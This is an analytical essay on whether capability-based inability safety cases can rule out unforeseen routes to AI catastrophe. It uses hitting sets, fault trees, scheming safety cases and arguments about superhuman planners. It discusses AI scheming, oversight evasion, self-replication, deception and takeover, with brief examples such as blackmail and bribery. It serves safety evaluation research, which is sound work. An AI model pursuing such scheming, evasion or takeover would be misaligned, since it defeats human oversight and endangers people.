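# Can a list of dangerous capabilities cover the routes a superhuman planner would find?

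## How a catastrophe is broken down into a list of capabilities

Dangerous-capability evaluations are tests that AI developers, government institutes and outside researchers run to learn whether an AI system could cause harm on a very large scale, or help a person cause it. Evaluators cannot safely test for the harm itself, so they pick an outcome, work out which abilities a system would need to cause it, and test for those abilities one at a time. When a system does not show these abilities, its developer may argue that it cannot cause the outcome, whatever its goals.

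That argument depends on how complete the list of abilities is. People write the list by starting from ways of causing the catastrophe that have already been thought of. If a system plans far better than its evaluators, it could find other ways, and some of those might require abilities nobody tested. One reply is that any plan, however surprising, must still work in the physical and social world using some finite set of real abilities, and that evaluators can test for those abilities without guessing the plan.

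A *capability* is something a system can reliably do when it tries, such as finding software flaws or persuading strangers. A *route* is a sequence of actions that ends in the catastrophe, together with the capabilities it uses. A *capability list* is the set of capabilities that an evaluator has named as relevant to a catastrophe and tests for. A list of routes or capabilities is *complete* if it leaves out nothing relevant. An evaluator who has never imagined an AI system blackmailing an engineer at a power company has an incomplete list of routes, but their capability list may still cover that route if it includes persuasion and coercion.

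### Where the lists come from

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an early list in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, naming six "cognitive superpowers" that would matter to a machine trying to take control of the world: intelligence amplification, strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, adds that some narrow skills could produce others, so that a system strong in AI research might build its own social skills. One reader commented that a system could also substitute one skill for another, using social manipulation to get human researchers to improve it, or hacking to obtain the money for that work. The comments also include a request for strategically important skills missing from Bostrom's list.

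*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) defines extreme risks as harm on the order of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or comparable disruption to the social and political order. It lists nine capabilities for evaluators to test: cyber-offense, deception, persuasion and manipulation, political strategy, weapons acquisition, long-horizon planning, AI development, situational awareness (a system's knowledge of what it is and whether it is in a test) and self-proliferation (escaping its environment and running copies elsewhere). The paper calls the list non-exhaustive and deliberately leaves out generally useful skills such as browsing the internet. It also notes that a user, hired workers or another AI system can sometimes supply a capability that the system under test lacks.

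The 2023 list is still in use. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study (a structured poll of experts) with 272 participants, defines the risk of "AI possessing dangerous capabilities" using eight of the list's nine entries, omitting long-horizon planning.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science that over 100 experts helped to prepare, lists seven capabilities relevant to loss of control. Loss of control means that AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is impossible or extremely costly.

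| Capability | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Agentic capabilities | Acting autonomously, making and executing plans, delegating tasks, using many kinds of tools, and reaching short-term and long-term goals despite obstacles |
| Deception | Behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others, including beliefs about the system's own objectives and actions |
| Theory of mind | Inferring and predicting people's beliefs, motives and reasoning |
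| Situational awareness | Accessing and using information about itself, about the processes that can modify it, or about the context in which it is running |
| Oversight evasion | Circumventing or disabling monitoring |
| Persuasion | Convincing others to take certain actions or hold certain beliefs |
| Autonomous replication and adaptation | Creating or maintaining copies or variants of itself in various circumstances |

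Bengio and colleagues call this list non-exhaustive and report that experts disagree about what combination or level of these capabilities loss of control would require. They also say that, to persist, a system would need offensive capabilities, which it could use to stop people from regaining control, but these are not among the seven capabilities in the table. They treat capability as only one of three factors. The system would also need a propensity to use its capabilities against human control, and people would have to deploy it somewhere that gave it the access and opportunity to do so.

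Other experts draw the list differently. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) lists eight properties: agency, autonomous replication, goal misgeneralization (learning a different goal from the intended one), persuasion, reward hacking (scoring well on a task through an unintended shortcut), self-preservation, situational awareness and strategic deception. Five of these match entries in the table fairly closely, and the other three look more like tendencies than abilities. Some of the difference surely comes from where the boundaries are drawn, since theory of mind could be counted as part of persuasion or deception. The paper describes the eight as properties identified as necessary for loss of control in threat models, which are accounts of how a harm could come about. The claim that they are necessary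 therefore rests on the accounts people have written, which don't show that every possible route needs these properties.

A test of one item on a list gives evaluators evidence about one part of a route. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cautions that positive results in experiments on replication or resistance to shutdown are evidence about component capabilities, and do not show that current systems can cause full loss of control. Developers who want to show that a system is safe reason from negative results instead, arguing that a system that fails on the components cannot complete the whole route.

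### From an outcome to a test

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) wrote out that inference step by step in *Safety Cases*. A safety case lays out a developer's reasons and evidence for believing that people can safely use a system for a particular purpose. The nuclear power and aviation industries already use them. Clymer and colleagues sort the arguments that could go into a safety case for AI into four kinds: the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, control measures would stop it from causing one, it would behave well even if it could cause one, or trustworthy AI advisers vouch for it. The first, called the *inability argument*, has to hold even for a system running on unmonitored servers with plenty of computing power.

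Evaluators start with an unacceptable outcome that is specific enough to analyse. They then list strategies that an AI system, or a person using one, could use to bring it about. Trying out these strategies would be dangerous, so the evaluators design *proxy tasks*, which are safe tasks chosen so that a system that fails them could not carry out the corresponding strategy. Finally, they train the system further on examples of the tasks, to bring out any hidden ability, and then run the tests.

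In one row of the illustrative table, the outcome is that AI systems autonomously acquire destructive power. The strategy is to survive and replicate profitably on the internet until the systems have accumulated significant financial resources. The proxy task is to set up an account on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, using a web browser and no human help. The reasoning is that a system that cannot sign up for an account could not earn money online, and without income it could not pay for the servers its copies would run on.

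This chain could break in two places. First, a system that fails to open a Mechanical Turk account might still earn money in other ways, such as ransomware, which Shevlane and colleagues mention. Better proxy tasks could fix that. Second, even if evaluators established that the system cannot support itself online by any means, they would have ruled out only one strategy for acquiring destructive power. The system might still reach the outcome in the first column through a strategy that does not start with self-support.

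In its general form the inability argument of Clymer and colleagues has six premises:

1. A red team, meaning people whose job is to look for ways to cause the harm, has identified strategies that users or the AI systems could pursue if nothing restricted the systems.
2. The red team has designed proxy tasks such that a system unable to do them is also unable to execute those strategies.
3. The AI systems cannot do the proxy tasks, even after fine-tuning (further training) aimed at those tasks.
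4. Fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever ability the systems have on the tasks.
5. The systems will remain unable to do the tasks for as long as they are in use, even as they learn or as people modify them.
6. The red team is "sufficiently competitive" with users and with the AI systems at identifying strategies for causing unacceptable outcomes.

The first five premises, if true, establish that the systems cannot execute the strategies the red team found. Only the sixth extends the conclusion to strategies the red team missed. Clymer and colleagues concede that red teams will inevitably miss some, so they ask only that the red team search about as well as whoever might cause the harm, not that it produce a complete list of routes.

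For human attackers, developers at least have a way to argue this, by identifying who the attackers might be, what resources they have and how badly they want to cause a catastrophe. Even then, the red team will probably not find the best scaffolding (the software that people build around a model to make it more effective), so Clymer and colleagues want a margin of safety. The argument is harder to make for the AI system itself. Clymer and colleagues suggest that developers use tests of its planning ability to argue that it is unlikely to devise strategies the red team has not considered. This is reasonable if the system plans poorly, but if it plans much better than the red team, the sixth premise looks false, and the other five are no substitute for it.

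The fourth premise has a smaller version of the same problem. If the fine-tuning data consist of human demonstrations, they show the system how humans do the task. Clymer and colleagues say one reason such training could fail to reveal an ability is that the system might succeed by a method missing from the demonstrations. So a test can miss a capability that is already on the list if the system would use a method nobody foresaw.

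Clymer and colleagues also rate inability arguments as weak in scalability, because a system able to automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous capabilities in their table, such as supporting itself profitably online. If they are right, an inability argument for such a system would probably fail on the listed capabilities alone, and the worry about unforeseen routes matters most for systems that are much better at planning than at the other abilities on the list.

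### The capability graph

Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, examine the same kind of argument for one threat: an AI system that covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend, which they call scheming. They split the risk into three factors:

P(unacceptable outcome from scheming) = P(can scheme) × P(will scheme | can scheme) × P(unacceptable outcome | will scheme)

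An inability argument is an argument that the first or the last factor is small. To establish that the last one is small, a developer must show that the system could not cause the outcome even if it schemed and nobody tried to stop it. Balesni and colleagues describe the underlying capability evaluation as a four-step procedure.

First, evaluators draw a graph with no loops, in which each node is a capability and an arrow between two nodes means that one depends on or influences the other. The capability of concern, labelled C₁, is at the top. Second, they define a suite of tasks that measure the capabilities in the graph. Third, they run the tasks and turn each result into a probability that the system can do that task. Fourth, they combine these probabilities into a single probability that the system has C₁. Balesni and colleagues point out that evaluators seldom do all of this explicitly,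 and usually don't draw the graph or assign the probabilities.

An invented example shows how much the result depends on the first step. Suppose the graph contains only one way to C₁, which needs capabilities A and B, and the tests indicate a 10% chance that the system has A and a 20% chance that it has B. If the two are independent, the probability that it has both is 0.1 × 0.2, or 2%. But suppose that capability D, which nobody put in the graph, would be enough for C₁ on its own, and that the system has a 50% chance of having it, independently of the others. The true probability that the system has the capabilities for C₁ is then 1 − (0.98 × 0.5), or 51%. The tests and the arithmetic were correct, but the 2% estimate is too low by a factor of about 25, and testing A and B more carefully would not have revealed the error.

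Balesni and colleagues call the assumption that rules this out *capability set completeness*. It requires the graph to capture all relevant capabilities that could allow an AI system to cause harm in the given setting. They consider it hard to verify, because the space of potentially harmful capabilities is vast and more advanced systems may acquire some that nobody considered. Evaluators can support the assumption by investing heavily in threat modeling, bringing in varied experts and updating the graph as research comes in, but they write that there is no agreed procedure for guaranteeing that threat modeling is complete. They extended the list themselves, adding sabotage of AI systems, sabotage of AI research, and the targeted persuasion of powerful individuals to the capabilities that developers already tested with human misuse in mind.

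Their assumption of capability set completeness differs from the sixth premise of Clymer and colleagues, which compares how well searchers find routes. The assumption is about capabilities, so a list could in principle satisfy it even if the people who wrote it overlooked many routes, as long as those routes required no capability missing from the list.

### Alarm and clearance

How much a gap in the list matters depends on what people use the list for. One use is as an *alarm*, where finding a listed capability in a model calls for action. Shevlane and colleagues propose treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that its goals are bad. AI companies' safety frameworks, as described in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), have a similar form. A company names dangerous capabilities,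 sets a threshold for each, and commits to further safeguards when a model crosses one. If the company has overlooked a capability, no alarm goes off for it, but the other alarms still work, so an incomplete list is still worth having.

The other use is as a *clearance*, where the absence of the listed capabilities counts as evidence that the system is safe. A safety case based on inability uses the list this way. Buhl and colleagues explain that a safety case assumes the system is unsafe until someone argues convincingly otherwise. The developer must therefore justify the thresholds in its framework and explain why a system below all of them is safe enough to deploy, not just report that the model stayed below them. That explanation appears to need a complete list of capabilities.

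In practice, evaluations meant to raise an alarm also come to be used to clear models for release. A company that releases a model because its evaluations found no dangerous capability is treating that result as evidence of safety, even if nobody wrote down the argument. Shevlane and colleagues warned in 2023 that highly capable models could find creative strategies that evaluators had not anticipated, and that too much faith in evaluation results could give developers a false sense of security and lead them to deploy risky models. Nevertheless, Balesni and colleagues observed in 2024 that AI developers were relying primarily on inability arguments to suggest that their current systems could not cause catastrophic harm.

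People who fear unforeseen routes to catastrophe and people who don't can both want stronger safeguards around a system that has just shown expert skill at breaking into computers. They disagree about whether failing every test on a human-written list can show that a system much better at planning than humans has no route to catastrophe.

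## When an incomplete list still proves inability

A red team can overlook most of the routes to a catastrophe and still be right that a system cannot cause one, because every missed route might require something the system cannot do. It can also test every relevant skill accurately and still reach the wrong conclusion, because skills the system has might combine into a route nobody considered. An evaluator therefore learns little from counting the gaps in a list, and needs to establish whether the system's missing capabilities block every route, including those nobody has thought of.

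### Routes as sets of capabilities

We can treat each route as the set of capabilities it requires, ignoring details such as the order of the steps. A high level of a skill counts as a separate capability, since a system that can persuade a stranger to click a link may not be able to persuade a general to disobey an order. A system that lacks even one capability in the set cannot complete the route.

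A system can follow a route to the catastrophe if and only if it has every capability the route requires. It is therefore unable to cause the catastrophe if and only if, for every route, it lacks at least one required capability.

Mathematicians call a set with this property a *hitting set*. *The minimal hitting set generation problem* (Gainer-Dewar and Vera-Licona, 2016) defines it as a set that intersects every set in a given family, and calls it minimal if no smaller part of it does the same. One use the paper describes is choosing antibiotics when any of several bacterial strains may be present. Each strain has a set of drugs that work against it, and a cocktail with at least one drug from every set covers all the strains. The cocktail will work against a strain that nobody sampled only if it happens to contain a drug effective against that strain.

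Gainer-Dewar and Vera-Licona also give an equivalent condition. In the terms used here, M is a hitting set exactly when H contains no complete route. An evaluator can therefore argue for inability in two ways. The first is to find a missing capability in every route, which requires knowing all the routes. The second is to show that the system could not bring about the outcome with the capabilities in H, however it combined them. This doesn't require naming any route, but the evaluator needs some reason to believe that nothing built from H alone would be enough.

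A requirement is a capability that every route to a catastrophe needs, so it is a hitting set with one member. A system that lacks a requirement cannot cause the catastrophe, whatever else it can do. A catastrophe with no requirements can still be out of reach if every route needs at least one capability that the system lacks.

### Adding unforeseen routes to a short list

Suppose a red team has found three routes, {a, b, c}, {a, d, e} and {b, d, f}. Tests show that the system has b, c, d and e but lacks a and f. Without a, it can't complete {a, b, c} or {a, d, e}, and without f, it can't complete {b, d, f}. No capability appears in all three routes, so lacking just one couldn't rule them all out. If the system learned either a or f, it could complete at least one of the known routes.

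Now suppose that other routes exist, which the red team did not find.

| Unforeseen route | What the tests showed | Can the system complete it? |
|---|---|---|
| {a, c, e} | The system has c and e but lacks a | No |
| {b, c, e} | The system has all three | Yes |
| {b, g} | The system has b, and nobody tested g | Unknown |

The route {a, c, e} is harmless. The red team's list of routes was incomplete, but its conclusion was right, and it would still be right with a thousand more unforeseen routes if they all needed a or f. If the evaluator had good reason to think every route needs a or f, the incomplete list would be enough to prove inability.

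The route {b, c, e} succeeds, although the red team had listed and tested every skill in it. Testing b, c and e more carefully would only confirm that the system has them. The red team overlooked the combination, and a complete list of capabilities does not prevent that mistake. Satisfying the assumption of capability set completeness in Balesni and colleagues' paper would not prevent it either, because a graph could include every relevant capability and still lack the arrows showing that b, c and e together lead to the outcome.

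The route {b, g} uses an ability nobody listed, so the tests give no evidence about it. If the evaluator added a test for g and found that the system lacked it, they could add g to M and rule out the route. Adding tests would not change the result for {b, c, e}.

The six listed capabilities can form 20 different sets of three, and the red team's list of routes contains three of them. Of the other 17, 13 include a or f, which this system lacks, and four do not: {b, c, d}, {b, c, e}, {b, d, e} and {c, d, e}. If one unforeseen route were drawn at random from the 17, there would be about a 76% chance that the system could not use it. That figure would offer little reassurance if the system were deliberately looking for a route, because it would ignore the 13 that need a skill it lacks. But the evaluator could rule out the other four together by showing that a system with only b, c, d and e could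 not cause the outcome.

A system may later gain a capability that it lacked during the tests. Balesni and colleagues note that arguing for inability from a lack of affordances, such as tools or access, becomes harder as systems become more autonomous, because a highly autonomous system could gain affordances without its deployer intending it. In the example, suppose the system could use d to obtain a, perhaps by hiring someone who has it. A system that started with only b, c and d could then take the known route {a, b, c}, just as if {b, c, d} were an unlisted route. M should therefore contain only capabilities that the system lacks and cannot obtain with the ones it has.

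### Path sets and cut sets

Reliability engineers use the same mathematics to work out how machines and networks fail. A *path set* is a set of components that keeps the system working as long as they all work, and a *cut set* is a set whose joint failure makes the system fail. *Constructive covers of a finite set* (2020), a mathematical paper on such systems, states that every minimal cut set shares at least one component with every minimal path set. If "the system works" stands for "the catastrophe happens", the routes are path sets, and the sets of capabilities whose absence would prevent the catastrophe are cut sets.

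In a fault tree, the names are the other way round. A fault tree is a diagram that breaks a failure, called the top event, down into the smaller events that could combine to cause it. *BFL* (2022), which presents a logic for reasoning about fault trees, defines a minimal cut set as a minimal set of events that together cause the top event. If the top event is a catastrophe caused by AI, the routes are therefore the cut sets, and a path set is a set of events whose prevention would prevent the catastrophe. One of the paper's examples has two minimal cut sets, {IW, H3} and {IT, H2}, where each label stands for an event. Preventing the failure means preventing at least one event in each cut set, so there are four minimal path sets, one for each way of taking one event from each cut set.

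Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a fault tree for a catastrophe in which a superintelligent AI seizes control from humanity. Near the top of the tree are six conditions that must all hold:

- superintelligence through self-improvement is possible
- people build an AI that can improve itself in this way
- containment fails
- human attempts to make the AI's goals safe fail
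- the AI does not make its own goals safe
- nothing deters the AI from acting unsafely

All six conditions must hold, so preventing any one prevents the top event, however many ways there are to bring about the others. But some of these conditions follow from the choice of top event. Barrett and Baum consider only AI systems that become superintelligent by improving themselves, and they acknowledge that other AI scenarios could also cause great harm. A catastrophe caused by an AI that humans had made superintelligent directly would not need the second condition and would not appear in the tree.

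A complete list of routes is enough to calculate every way of blocking them. *Structure functions and minimal path sets* (2014) cites a method for generating all the minimal cut sets from the minimal path sets, and the reverse. The red team's three routes have seven minimal hitting sets: {a, b}, {a, d}, {a, f}, {b, d}, {b, e}, {c, d} and {c, e, f}. A system that lacks every capability in at least one of these sets cannot complete any of the known routes. The calculation is correct for those three routes, but when someone discovers the route {b, c, e}, {a, d} and {a, f} stop being hitting sets, because neither contains b, c or e.

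Some fields have complete lists to start from. Gainer-Dewar and Vera-Licona describe how biologists look for ways to stop a particular chemical reaction in a cell. The biologists represent the cell's metabolism as a matrix of what each reaction consumes and produces, then compute all the minimal sets of reactions that can run in a steady state and include the target. Each minimal hitting set of this family is a set of reactions whose removal would stop the target, with no unnecessary removals. The matrix might leave out a reaction, but if it is accurate, the computation finds even combinations that no biologist had thought of. Nobody has such a matrix for the ways of causing a catastrophe.

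An example in Fiaschi, Vitucci and colleagues (2026), *Methods for Path Set Attribute Calculation in Network Systems*, shows what can happen when someone has the list without the map. Their network has seven points, labelled A to G, and eight one-way links. The list contains three paths from A to G:

- A→B→D→E→G
- A→B→D→F→G
- A→C→D→F→G

Removing the links B→D and F→G breaks all three listed paths, but the unlisted path A→C→D→E→G still works. It uses only links from the listed paths, joining the beginning of one to the end of another, much as {b, c, e} combines skills the red team already knew about. Fiaschi and colleagues find twelve minimal cuts for the three listed paths, eight of which also break the unlisted path. Anyone with a map of the network can identify those eight, but someone who has only the list of paths may not know that they need to check.

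### Claims about every route

An evaluator who cannot list all the routes needs some other reason to think that the missing capabilities close them. One option is to claim that every route shares a requirement. Google DeepMind did this in a safety case for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model, where it argued that the model cannot cause severe harm through scheming. It claimed that a system would need both basic situational awareness and stealth at the level of the most skilled humans to do this, and that the model does not have both. If this is right, lacking either capability would close every route, including routes DeepMind never considered.

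Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) tested that claim in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* by looking for cases of severe harm without stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and caused an estimated $2 billion or more in losses in the UK alone. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. Neither incident involved skilled concealment. Access to a privileged system and a failure of the ordinary controls were enough to cause the harm.

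These examples count against the claim but don't refute it. The reviewers set the threshold for severe harm at losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties, and Knight Capital's losses fall below it. The CrowdStrike outage is above the threshold, but it was an accident. A system trying to cause such an outage would have to deliberately get a harmful change through review, which might take some stealth, though perhaps much less than the most skilled humans have. Even if some routes need no stealth, the conclusion could still hold, because those routes might need situational awareness, which the model might lack. The reviewers questioned this requirement too, finding that the sources DeepMind cited support at most the weaker claim that situational awareness comes in degrees and matters for safety.

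In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) revisited the argument while building a safety case for a fictional robotics company that wants to use an AI coding agent. They were surprised that DeepMind had not proved that all risk pathways require stealth and situational awareness, because safety engineers commonly list the hazards and pathways first and then argue that they have dealt with each. Their own case divides the risk by pathway and adds controls, such as physical limits on the robots that software cannot override. They expect to drop the inability argument from future versions.

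Starting from a list of pathways makes it easier to see what the argument covers, but an evaluator who finds a missing capability in every listed pathway has a hitting set for those pathways only. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) explains that a safety case claiming to have identified all key hazards can use the results of risk modeling as part of its evidence. The strength of that evidence depends on the quality of the search that produced it. DeepMind's approach would cover unforeseen routes if its claim about them were true, but that is difficult to show. Controls such as the physical limits on the robots also offer some protection, because they can block a harmful action even if nobody foresaw the plan behind it.

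Balesni and colleagues treat the ability to reason about scheming as a prerequisite for every harm that a scheming system could cause. An AI system without this ability would not work out for itself that it should play along with its overseers or try to evade them. However, they point out that a malicious person or another AI system could fine-tune a model to carry out a plan it could not have devised, such as inserting vulnerabilities into critical software. An inability argument therefore needs to specify whether "the system" means the model alone or the model together with whoever fine-tuned it, because that determines whether this route avoids the prerequisite.

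Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets capability thresholds by analysing the "main foreseeable paths" to severe harm, but defines each threshold as the "minimal set of capabilities a model must possess" to cause that harm. If "must" applies only to the foreseeable paths, the definition is reasonable, but a model below every threshold might still cause the harm by another path. If it applies to every path, Google needs an argument that unforeseen paths require the same capabilities. This matters because Google calls the thresholds an important component of how it decides whether a risk is acceptable, so they are more than alarms.

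### The chance that an unknown route is open

Evaluators may think that the capabilities a system lacks probably close any given route, but small doubts about each route can add up. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 20 unknown routes, and each has an independent 5% chance of being open because it requires none of the capabilities the system lacks. The chance that all 20 are closed is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the chance that at least one is open is about 64%. To bring that down to 5%, evaluators would need to reduce the chance for each route to about 0.26%.

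The 64% figure depends heavily on the routes being independent. Suppose instead that the evaluator is 95% confident that all 20 routes share a bottleneck, a capability that they all need and the system lacks. Assume that if the evaluator is wrong, all the routes are open. Each route still has a 5% chance of being open, but now they are either all open or all closed, so the chance that at least one is open is also 5%.

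The opposite can happen if the evaluator knows that exactly one of the 20 routes avoids the missing skills but has no idea which. Each route again has a 5% chance of being open, but one of them is certainly open.

| How the 20 routes are related | Chance that a given route is open | Chance that at least one is open |
|---|---|---|
| 95% chance of a shared bottleneck; otherwise all are open | 5% | 5% |
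| 80% chance of a shared bottleneck; otherwise each has an independent 25% chance | 5% | About 20% |
| All independent | 5% | About 64% |
| Exactly one is open, but nobody knows which | 5% | 100% |

An evaluator who examines routes one at a time and finds each unlikely to be open cannot tell from that which of these rows applies. Good evidence of a shared bottleneck can therefore be worth more than evidence against many separate routes. But relying on a bottleneck makes the conclusion depend heavily on one claim, and a mistake about it could leave many routes open at once.

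Network engineers face the same dependence. Fiaschi and colleagues assign each link in their example a probability of failing. Adding these probabilities along each of the three listed paths gives fault probabilities of 3.4%, 2.3% and 2.25%. If the paths were independent, the chance of all three failing together would be the product, about 0.0018%. But the paths share links, and a break in one shared link can disable two paths. Fiaschi and colleagues therefore calculate the probability from the minimal cuts, which gives about 0.05%, nearly 30 times as much. Shared links mean that backup paths protect a telecommunications company less than they seem to. But they help someone trying to show that a catastrophe is out of reach, because one missing capability can close several routes.

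The 64% in the example is the chance that the system has the capabilities for at least one of the 20 routes, not the chance of a catastrophe. The system might never try any of them, might lack the access it needs, or might try and fail. If the route {b, c, e} had three steps and the system had an independent 50% chance of success at each, it would complete the route one time in eight. People could also notice what it was doing and stop it.

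A system that cannot do something reliably may still do it occasionally. Suppose the system in the example succeeds at capability a one time in ten. A test would probably record a as missing, and the evaluator would treat {a, b, c} as closed. But if the system could make 20 independent attempts and nobody intervened, its chance of succeeding at least once would be 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. The evaluator can count a as missing only if the system is unlikely to succeed even once in all the attempts it could make.

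## The objection that a smarter planner finds routes we cannot foresee

An evaluator who finds a missing capability in every known route has dealt with the plans that people have thought of. Critics of inability arguments object that a system that plans much better than people would not limit itself to those plans. In full, the objection has five premises:

1. Evaluators can clear a system on grounds of inability only if they know every route to the catastrophe, or know that every route, including those they have not found, needs something the system lacks.
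2. A system that plans far better than the evaluators, acting in a domain as complicated as the real world, will consider routes that they have not considered.
3. Some of those routes would work with the capabilities the system has.
4. The evaluators could not find those routes in advance, or would not recognise them as working.
5. The evaluators do not know that every route needs something the system lacks.

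Premises 2 to 4 imply only that the evaluators' list of routes is incomplete. That alone doesn't prevent a clearance, so the objection also needs premise 5.

Premise 3 is stronger than the objection needs. If it is true of a particular system, that system can cause the catastrophe, and clearing it would be a mistake. But a clearance is already unjustified if some unforeseen route might work and the evaluators cannot show that the chance of this is acceptably small.

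### Predicting a better player's moves

The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge once tried to write a story about a human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell's rejection letter began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." An author cannot work out what a character much cleverer than the author would do. *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on the reference site Arbital, quotes Vinge's account of the rejection.

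Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, named *Vingean unpredictability* after Vinge. In *Cognitive uncontainability*, Yudkowsky (2015) describes it as our inability to predict exactly what an agent will do because it is smarter than we are. His example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Anyone who could predict all of Deep Blue's moves could play at least as well as Deep Blue by making those moves.

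The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy turned this idea into a proof by contradiction. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, sets out to show that we cannot "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions of a smarter-than-human system, even if we know its goals. The proof has four steps:

1. Suppose a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.
2. That person could then make the same decisions.
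3. The person would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence.
4. A superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so the supposition is false.

This argument is persuasive only for people working unaided. Someone with a copy of Deep Blue could predict its moves by running the copy, so Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* restricts the claim to prediction "without machine aid". The proof also does not rule out predicting some of a superintelligence's decisions. A person who knows tic-tac-toe well can often predict a perfect player's next move, however smart that player is in other ways.

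The argument has a larger gap when applied to capability lists, because you can be unable to predict an act and still know what it must use. If Deep Blue plays White, it has 20 legal first moves, and you may have no idea which it will choose. But you know that it will move a pawn or a knight, because no other piece can move yet. An evaluator might likewise be unable to guess which route a system would take but be sure that every route needs a certain capability. In chess, that knowledge comes from the rules. Premise 5 is the claim that evaluators have nothing equivalent for the real world, and Yampolskiy's proof doesn't support that claim.

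Yampolskiy allows that people can predict smarter systems better than chance, and he thinks all sufficiently intelligent agents will converge on the same instrumental goals, meaning goals that are useful for achieving almost anything else. He also cites Israeli and Goldenfeld, who found that some physical processes are predictable at a coarser level even though nobody can predict their details without simulating every step.

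### Predicting who wins

As a chess program gets stronger, we become less sure of its next move and more sure that it will win. *Vingean uncertainty* illustrates this with an imaginary player called RandomBlue. Suppose that on each turn you assign a probability to every move Deep Blue could make, and RandomBlue picks its move at random according to those probabilities. You have the same expectations about each player's next move, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. If Deep Blue makes a move you thought very unlikely, you should suspect that the move has an advantage you missed, whereas the same move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

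When a good planner chooses a route that evaluators did not foresee, it does so because it predicts the route will work, as Deep Blue did with its surprising moves. Evaluators should therefore not estimate the route's chance of success as if it were a random pick from all the routes they missed.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of his institute, build on the same asymmetry in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They call a prediction an *easy call* if almost every path leads to the same outcome, and a *hard call* if the answer depends on details nobody can work out. Quirk, in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, quotes two of their examples. We can predict that you won't win the lottery, even though we can't predict which numbers you will choose or which will come up. We also know that an ice cube will melt in a glass of hot water, though we can't calculate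 where each molecule will end up. Adler's review, which has the same title as the book, gives their example of the chess engine Stockfish, which will beat you though you can't be sure which moves it will play.

Yudkowsky and Soares consider it "a very easy call" that a superintelligence could defeat humanity, but hard to predict how. Their best guess is that it would use technology we didn't think was possible, and they compare us to the Aztecs facing guns. If they are right, something like premise 3 is true of a superintelligence even though nobody can say which route it would take.

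The examples rest on much better evidence than this conclusion does. We know the odds of a lottery, physics explains why ice melts, and Stockfish has played an enormous number of games, but nobody has observed a conflict between humanity and a superintelligence. Quirk agrees that a superintelligence could defeat us, but objects that the comparison with physics implies as much certainty as a natural law. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a critical review, treats this as the strongest part of the book's case. The book also includes a case where the easy prediction was wrong, that of the flight attendant Vesna Vulović, who survived when her plane broke up in 1972.

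Even if the call is right, it concerns a superintelligence, which the book defines as a system that exceeds "every human at almost every mental task". We can't infer from it whether a system that plans much better than its evaluators but lacks some listed capability, such as expert persuasion, could also defeat humanity.

### Rich domains

Premise 5 needs a reason to doubt that evaluators know what every route must use. Unpredictability doesn't provide one, but Yudkowsky's wider concept of *cognitive uncontainability* comes closer. An agent is cognitively uncontainable in a domain if we can't hold all its possible strategies in our minds and can't make sharp predictions about what it can and can't do. His example is a strong chess program playing a novice. The program is uncontainable on the board, because the novice can't imagine everything it might do there, but it is easily containable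 in the wider world, because the novice knows it won't reach out and knock over the pieces.

An agent can be uncontainable without being smarter than us. Yudkowsky notes that a less competent AI could surprise us by searching among strategies that humans find hard to explore, and he thinks this explains most anecdotes about surprising behaviour by AI algorithms.

Whether a strong planner is uncontainable depends partly on where it acts. A domain is *rich* relative to our own intelligence to the extent that it meets two conditions:

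- The possible strategies are too numerous and irregular for us to search through all the best ones.
- The known rules of the domain do not let us easily establish that an event cannot happen or that a goal is out of reach.

If we can't search all the best strategies, we are likely to miss routes, as premises 2 and 4 require. If the known rules don't tell us what is impossible, we will also struggle to find something every route needs, which supports premise 5.

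People can learn to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so even a perfect opponent can only draw against them. Chess has far too many strategies for anyone to search, but its rules still place firm limits on what can happen on the board. Those limits hold only if the players do nothing except make legal moves. Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* lists other ways to win a real game of chess, including bribing the opponent with candy, drugging them, switching pieces while they look away, and sabotaging the cameras to make it look as if the opponent cheated. Yudkowsky points out that even in tic-tac-toe, a program that could use its transistors as a radio and get onto the internet could offer a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch its human opponent.

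For a safety argument, the richness of an AI system's domain depends more on what the system can affect than on the task it is meant to do. An evaluator who has tested a program only at tic-tac-toe needs a separate reason to believe that it can't reach the internet.

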